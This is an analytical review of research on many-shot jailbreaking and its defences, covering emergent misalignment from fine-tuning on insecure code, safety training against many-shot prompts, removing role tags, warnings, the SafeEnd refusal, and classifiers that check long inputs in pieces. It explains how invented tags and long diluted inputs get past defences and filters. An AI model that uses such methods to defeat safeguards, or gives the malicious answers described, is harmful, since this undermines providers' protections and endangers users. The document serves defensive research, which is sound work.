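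Betley and colleagues trained another model on the same insecure code, but with requests in which the user explicitly asked for security flaws, for instance for teaching. This model didn't become broadly misaligned in the same way, so the insecure code alone doesn't explain the result. A model trained on secure code didn't become broadly misaligned either. The researchers suggest that the result depends on the intention that the examples imply. Secretly giving a user dangerous code seems malicious in a way that supplying a requested teaching example doesn't.

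Emergent misalignment differs from the result of an ordinary fine-tuning attack. Models trained on insecure code usually still refused openly harmful requests, while models trained to comply with such requests did so without showing the same broad misalignment. A model could therefore have a low attack success rate and still give malicious answers to innocent questions.

The effect is stronger on some questions than on others. Betley and colleagues found more misaligned answers when a question's format resembled the training data, such as when they asked for the answer as Python code. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* measured this more generally by comparing the model's activations for each test question with those for the training data. The further apart they were, the less malicious the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be.

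The same paper compared the effects of fine-tuning and in-prompt examples on four models. The prompt contained eight malicious answers to open questions. A judge model scored the models' replies to other questions from 0 (harmless) to 100 (clearly evil).

| Method | Average score | Correlation between distance and score |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on insecure code | 27.7 | −0.75 |
| Eight malicious examples in the prompt | 17.5 | +0.43 |
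| An instruction to be evil | 49.9 | −0.08 |

A negative correlation means that answers became less malicious as questions got further from the training data. The paper takes the different correlations as evidence that fine-tuning doesn't simply give a model an evil character. But the distances seem to be measured from the insecure code in all three cases. The prompted models had never seen that code, so there was little reason for their answers to depend on how far a question was from it.

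The average scores also don't show whether prompt examples on a narrow subject can cause misalignment on other subjects. The eight examples were openly malicious answers to general questions, so their subject was already broad. A fair comparison would put insecure code in the prompt and ask the same unrelated questions. The paper cites a preprint on narrow examples that claims prompts can also have this effect, and the fine-tuning results give no reason to rule it out.

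## What reduces the effect, and at what cost?

A provider can train a model to resist many-shot prompts, change a prompt before the model processes it, or use a second model to block harmful prompts and replies. Each approach has worked well in at least one experiment. Most of these experiments used attacks that hadn't been adapted to get around the defence, and several didn't check whether the model still handled harmless requests properly.

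### Training on the attack itself

Ordinary safety training increases the number of examples the attack needs but doesn't prevent it. Anil and colleagues fitted the power law at several points during a model's supervised and reinforcement learning. As training went on, insulting and deceptive answers became less likely and the intercept rose, but the exponent didn't fall. Reinforcement learning can also make a model's probabilities more extreme, which would raise the negative log-likelihood of any rare answer. To check whether this explained the higher intercept, they evened out Claude 2.0's probabilities to different degrees. Even the best setting lowered the intercept by much less than reinforcement learning had raised it.

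They then put the attack into the training data. For supervised learning, each prompt contained 1 to 10 examples and a final question, followed by a harmless reply for the model to learn. The example questions, the example answers and the final question could each be harmful or harmless, giving eight kinds of prompt. After training on about a billion tokens, the model was less likely to give harmful answers, but the curve was about as steep as before.

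A second experiment used reinforcement learning on an early version of Claude Instant, another Anthropic model. Many-shot prompts with up to 10 examples replaced the usual harmful requests, and a scoring model penalised harmful replies. Again the intercept rose and the exponent stayed about the same, even when attacks made up as much as half of the training prompts.

On this evidence, enough examples would eventually overcome the training. The number needed is hard to estimate because the supervised test stopped at 30 examples. The test also measured only the probability of fixed harmful answers, which can rise while a model still refuses almost every request.

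Ackerman and Panickssery got a better result with far less data. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 texts. Some were many-shot attacks with 8 to 65 examples, each attack ending in a refusal or a polite answer. The rest were ordinary conversations, included to preserve the model's normal manner, and a few number puzzles that the model could solve only by learning from examples. Half of the attacks used the model's real role tags, and the other half put the whole dialogue inside the user's message with invented tags.

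The researchers tested the model on 100 new prompts of each kind. The table gives the share of replies that Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged inappropriate. The prompts contained 48 examples, except in the third row, where they contained 28.

| Questions in the attack | Before training, real tags | Before training, invented tags | After training, real tags | After training, invented tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
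| Harmful, from the same source as the training data | 44% | 1% | 2% | 2% |
| Harmful, from a second source | 29% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Harmful, from a third source | 21% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Harmless, with insulting answers | 96% | 73% | 0% | 1% |

The other judge, GPT-4 Turbo, gave nearly the same figures except for insults with invented tags before training, where its figure was 54% instead of 73%.

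Training also flattened the curve. Adding examples no longer made the unwanted answer more likely on the second and third sets of harmful questions or on the insults. It still did on the first set, though less than before. Extrapolating from the first set, Ackerman and Panickssery estimated that harmful replies would return at about 256 examples.

### Why the two results conflict

The two papers disagree about whether training can change the exponent, but they differ in almost every part of the experiment.

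| | Anil and colleagues | Ackerman and Panickssery |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Anthropic models, including an early Claude Instant | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Examples per training attack | 1 to 10 | 8 to 65 |
| Amount of training | About a billion tokens (supervised) or 200 steps (reinforcement learning) | About 4,000 texts, each used once |
| Examples per test attack | 1 to 30 (supervised) | 0 to 48 |
| Evidence | Probability of a fixed harmful answer | The same, plus judged replies |
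| Effect on the curve | Higher, about equally steep | Flatter, and level on three of four test sets |

Prompt length is one possible reason. Ackerman and Panickssery tested prompts no longer than those in their training data, whereas Anil and colleagues tested prompts up to three times the training length. A model might learn to resist only prompts of the lengths it was trained on. That can't be the whole explanation, though, because the curve Anil and colleagues fitted also covered the trained lengths and was still steep.

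Ackerman and Panickssery credit the invented tags for the model's broader resistance, reporting that without these prompts it didn't extend beyond the training data. Varied tags may teach a model to disregard compliant answers in any layout, instead of recognising one kind of prompt. Model size could matter too, since Anil and colleagues found that larger models tend to learn faster from examples.

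Testing the trained Llama model on longer prompts would have helped. The researchers stopped at 48 examples because they took its context window to be 8,192 tokens, but Kim and colleagues ran the same model on prompts of about 128,000 tokens. If harmful replies do return at around 256 examples, the two papers disagree less about long prompts than their conclusions suggest. Settling this would require training the same model both with and without invented tags, then judging its replies to prompts with several hundred examples.

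Ackerman and Panickssery also tried activation steering. Weak steering had no effect, and strong steering disrupted learning from harmless examples as well. In another version of their training, the model also had to predict the fabricated assistant's words, so that it would learn to tell the fake assistant from the real one. This flattened the curve remarkably well, but they abandoned it because the model might also have learned the bad behaviour.

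### Removing role tags

A provider can delete role tags from the text that users send, which forces an attacker to mark the speakers in some other way. The experiment on Llama 3.1 8B simulated this with invented tags. Before any extra training, these tags cut the rate of inappropriate replies to harmful questions from 21–44% to 1% or less. Insults remained common, at 54% or 73% depending on the judge.

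Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that such a small model partly failed to recognise the invented tags as a dialogue, and that removing tags would protect a larger model less. But the model continued the insulting pattern in most dialogues with the same kind of tags, which suggests that this is only part of the reason. The model may need less evidence to be rude than to answer a harmful question.

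In Anil and colleagues' insult experiment on Claude 2.0, a larger model, changing the format seemed to make the attack more effective, so a provider can't assume that an unfamiliar format will weaken it.

Deleting tags from messages also doesn't stop users from submitting invented turns through an API that accepts a conversation history, because the provider's software adds real tags to those turns. To prevent this, the provider would have to keep a record of each conversation and reject any history that didn't match. Developers could then no longer supply sample replies in their house style as earlier turns. The defence isn't available for downloaded models, because the user controls the whole text.

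### Warnings and refusals before the question

Anil and colleagues tested two defences that added text to a many-shot prompt. The first, which Wei and colleagues had proposed for shorter attacks, put 20 harmful questions with refusals before the attack. The second put a warning before the attack and a shorter reminder after the final question. In the warning, they told Claude 2.0 that the question might be a trick but might also be harmless, so it should consider the intent carefully.

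With 205 examples in the attack, the refusals cut its success rate from 61% to 54%, and the warnings cut it to 2%. The paper's main text attributes these figures to the deception category, but its appendix describes a test set of 256 questions from all the harm categories. If the appendix is right, 61% is an average over several kinds of request, which could explain why the success rate was 73% for deception alone in another of the paper's experiments with the same number of examples.

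The two defences differ clearly on either reading. With 256 questions, 2% is about five harmful replies and 54% is nearly 140. The drop from 61% to 54% may be partly chance, but refusals had a similarly small effect at every length from 8 to 205 examples. Chen and colleagues also found a small effect: ten refusals at the start lowered the rate on Llama 3.1 8B from 63.5% to 55.0%.

The refusals were at a disadvantage because the attack's examples outnumbered them ten to one and all came between them and the final question. A provider could add more refusals to longer prompts, but Anil and colleagues consider it impractical to use a defence that has to grow with the attack. They always used the warning and the reminder together, so it's unclear which had the larger effect.

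### One refusal after the question

Chen and colleagues tested how the position of a defensive example affects attack success. Their defence, SafeEnd, adds one fixed example in which someone asks how to get round a system's security checks and the assistant declines. The table gives attack success rates on Llama 3.1 8B with this example in different places. The paper labels the attacks as containing 32 examples. Crescendo is the attack that escalates over a real conversation.

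| Position of the refusal | Many-shot, HarmBench | Many-shot, AdvBench | Crescendo, HarmBench | Crescendo, AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No refusal added | 63.5% | 74.8% | 77.0% | 86.2% |
| At the start | 58.0% | 69.0% | 71.5% | 80.3% |
| In the middle of the attack | 42.5% | 51.2% | 55.8% | 63.0% |
| After the user's question | 4.2% | 4.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

When placed after the question, the refusal also lowered the HarmBench rate for many-shot attacks from 39.5% to 3.5% on Qwen2.5 7B, from 10.2% to 4.5% on GPT-4o and from 10.5% to 4.2% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. It remained effective as attacks grew longer. In a test with 32 to 256 examples, the rate never exceeded 4.2% on any of the four models.

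Chen and colleagues explain this through the activation drift that they observed in many-shot prompts. They write the total shift in the activations of the user's question x as

ΔZ(x) ≈ ΔZ_harm(x) + ΔZ_safe(x)

The first term is the shift caused by the harmful examples, and the second is an opposite shift caused by the refusal. They claim that the second term moves the question back to the region where the model refuses.

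This can't be right for a refusal that comes after the question. The language models in these tests are causal, meaning that the activations at each position depend only on the tokens up to that point:

z_t = f(w₁, …, w_t)

Adding text after the question does not change any activation z_t within the question, so ΔZ_safe(x) is zero. A refusal at the start could change these activations, but it helped least in that position.

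The effect of position also contradicts their explanation of why one refusal can outweigh many harmful examples. They argue that safety training has concentrated refusals in a small region of the model's activations, so an example of refusing pushes the model unusually strongly towards refusal. If that fully explained the effect, the push should be strong wherever the example appears, but moving it from the start to the end cut the attack's success rate from 58.0% to 4.2%.

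The refusal can still change the activations at later positions, including the one from which the model predicts the first word of its reply. A simpler explanation is that the model gives most weight to the last answer in the prompt, as GPT-3 did with the last film reviews. That would explain why position matters without assuming any change in how the model represents the question.

Another problem with the new position is that the prompt ends with a different question, which already has an answer, instead of the user's question. The model might refuse the user's request, as intended, but it might also repeat its apology about the security checks or ask what the user wants next. LlamaGuard-3, the judge, would probably classify all of these replies as safe, so a low attack success rate doesn't show that the model responded to the user's request.

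Tests on harmless tasks are partly reassuring. With the refusal added, Llama 3.1 8B's score on the GSM8K maths problems fell only from 78.1 to 77.8, so the model must usually have found the problem and solved it. But those prompts didn't contain a many-shot attack. A researcher could replace the last question of an attack with a harmless one, such as how to boil an egg, and see whether the model answers or apologises. Reading a sample of the replies to real attacks would also help.

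### Separate filters

A filter blocks some of the main model's inputs or outputs without changing the model itself. The simplest kind flags improbable text. In tests by Chen and colleagues, one such filter lowered the HarmBench rate on Llama 3.1 8B only from 63.5% to 56.5%, probably because many-shot prompts consist of ordinary sentences.

Other filters are language models trained to recognise harmful content. Anthropic trains its filters, called Constitutional Classifiers, on synthetic examples that other models generate from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. A successor from 2026 evaluates each reply together with the conversation that led to it. It runs a check that uses little compute on every exchange, and a more compute-intensive check only on suspicious ones.

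Context helps a filter interpret a reply, but it also makes the filter's input longer. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested 15 openly available filters on inputs of different lengths, counting strict and loose settings of the same model separately. The inputs were short harmful or harmless texts placed inside neutral Wikipedia passages, with a total length of 256 to 32,768 words. On average, the filters caught 76% of the harmful texts at the shortest length and 25% at the longest. Their accuracy on harmless texts hardly changed.

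Extra text could lower detection by diluting the harmful text, or because the filter has trouble with any long input. To separate these effects, the researchers filled the whole input with copies of the harmful text. Detection then fell only from 85% to 68%, so most of the loss seen with extra text came from dilution.

Measurements inside six of the filters support this. At the position where a filter makes its decision, attention to the harmful text was three to five times lower in the longest inputs than in the shortest. In inputs of 8,000 words or more, hiding the Wikipedia text from the filters' attention raised detection from 48% to 70%. Hiding the harmful text instead, and leaving an equal amount of Wikipedia text visible, lowered detection to 24%.

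A many-shot prompt is harmful from beginning to end, so dilution should be less of a problem. Chen, Wu and Hu also ran the six filters on 320 many-shot prompts. Average detection was 74%, but it fell from 93% for the shortest prompts to 39% for the longest. The filters differed widely:

| Filter | Many-shot prompts caught |
|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B (strict) | 100% |
| PolyGuard 7B | 99.7% |
| NemotronGuard V3 8B | 80.6% |
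| NemotronGuard V2 8B | 75.6% |
| LlamaGuard-3 8B | 75.0% |
| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | 10.6% |

YuFeng-XGuard scored low because it gave no valid verdict in 88% of cases, which the researchers attribute to the examples in the prompt. A filter that is itself a language model can pick up a pattern from the text it is supposed to judge.

Splitting the input into pieces of 64 to 512 words and having the filter check each one separately solves both problems. The system blocks the whole input if any piece is harmful. With this change, all six filters caught every many-shot prompt. But the test set contained no harmless prompts, so a filter that blocked everything would also have scored 100%.

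Checking more pieces creates more chances for a false alarm. If a filter wrongly flags a harmless piece with probability f, and its errors are independent, the chance that it flags at least one of N pieces is

1 − (1 − f)^N

If a filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless pieces and its errors are independent, it has a 47% chance of flagging at least one piece in a harmless input split into 64. Real errors aren't independent, but false alarms did increase on Wikipedia passages. At 32,768 words, the filters wrongly flagged 35% of harmless inputs split into 512-word pieces and 75% of those split into 64-word pieces.

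These rates don't predict how many ordinary users would be blocked. Many of the harmless texts came from safety benchmarks, some of which contain requests that only look dangerous, so they were harder to classify than normal traffic. But the researchers had also removed any Wikipedia passage that any of several filters flagged as unsafe. A real novel or a long court judgment hasn't been screened this way and might set off more false alarms.

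A second fix keeps the input whole and sharpens the attention heads that respond most to harmful text. It raised average detection of many-shot prompts only from 74% to 80%, but caused fewer false alarms. It needs access to the filter's internal computation, so it can't be used on a filter available only through an API.

### What the defences cost

The table compares the two training methods and the defences that had the largest measured effects. "Not reported" means the experiment gave no result for that cost.

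| Defence | Refusals of harmless requests | Learning from useful examples | Computation and delay | Attack adapted to the defence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, Anil and colleagues | Not reported | Not reported for useful tasks | Extra training | No |
| Training, Ackerman and Panickssery | Fewer than before | Unchanged on one task | One short training run | Only by changing the tags |
| Removing role tags | Not reported | Not reported | Almost none | Yes, with invented tags |
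| Warnings before and after | Not reported | Not reported | A short extra text | No |
| SafeEnd | 9.0% to 9.2%, and 8.0% to 8.4%, on Llama | Not reported | About 0.05 seconds | No |
| Filtering in pieces | 17% to 29% on test texts | Not reported | 1.4 to 2.9 times the filter's tokens | No |

The figures for filtering in pieces come from a version that sets the piece size by the length of the input and sometimes leaves the input whole. Sharpening attention heads raised the false alarm rate on the same texts from 17% to 22% and used about 1.5 to 1.8 times as many tokens.

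Training has the best evidence that it doesn't worsen a model's handling of harmless requests, at least for one model. Ackerman and Panickssery tested 200 harmless requests that look dangerous, and the trained model refused fewer of them than the original did. They also tested in-context learning with up to 64 examples pairing strings of ones and zeros with the words for odd and even, without any instructions, and the trained model did as well as the original. Its average MT-Bench score went from 7.85 to 7.73, a difference that could easily be chance.

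The trained model's style changed in long, harmless conversations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared replies in pairs and rated the original model's reply better about 52% of the time and the trained model's about 23%. The trained model explained less and wrote fewer lists, but it gave better refusals that referred to the request and offered other help. Ackerman and Panickssery expect that more varied conversations in the training data would reduce the loss of style.

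Other training methods have larger side effects. Chen and colleagues tested one called MUSE, which trains a model to stay safe over several turns. It lowered the many-shot success rate on Llama 3.1 8B from 63.5% to 25.0%, but it also raised refusals on XSTest, a set of safe questions that resemble dangerous ones, from 9% to 28%, and lowered the GSM8K score from 78.1 to 75.8. The same team found that adding SafeEnd changed these scores very little. The largest relative increase in refusals was from 1.6% to 3.2%, for Qwen2.5 7B on OKTest, another set of harmless questions.

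We don't yet know whether SafeEnd interferes with useful examples, because the tests included long documents but not long lists of examples. Suppose a company gives a model 200 customer complaints, each with the department that should handle it, and then a new complaint. With SafeEnd, the last answer in the prompt is an apology instead of a department. The model may ignore the apology, as it did with maths problems, but those didn't depend on continuing a pattern. Anil and colleagues say that the effect of warnings on normal use also still needs testing.

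A filter that checks each part of a prompt could block useful examples. For instance, a moderator who wants a model to sort abusive comments may supply hundreds of real, labelled ones, and the filter would probably flag some of them. A filter that checks only the model's reply would avoid this, because the reply is just a label.

Most of these defences add little delay. On a prompt with 64 examples, SafeEnd added about 0.05 seconds, ten refusals at the start added about 0.3 seconds, and the filter for improbable text added about 0.9 seconds. A filter can process pieces of a long input at the same time, so the extra tokens cost money more than they add delay.

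The last column of the table is the main reason for caution. Invented tags are a direct response to the removal of real ones, but nobody searched for prompts that would defeat the trained model, the warnings, SafeEnd or the filters. Crescendo and X-Teaming do adjust to a model's replies during a conversation, which makes SafeEnd's rates of 0% against them more impressive. But neither attack was designed to defeat SafeEnd, and an attacker could study its fixed example, which is public. In a stricter test, skilled testers would have a full description of the defence and a set amount of time to defeat it. The results would include both their success rate and the share of harmless requests refused under the same settings.
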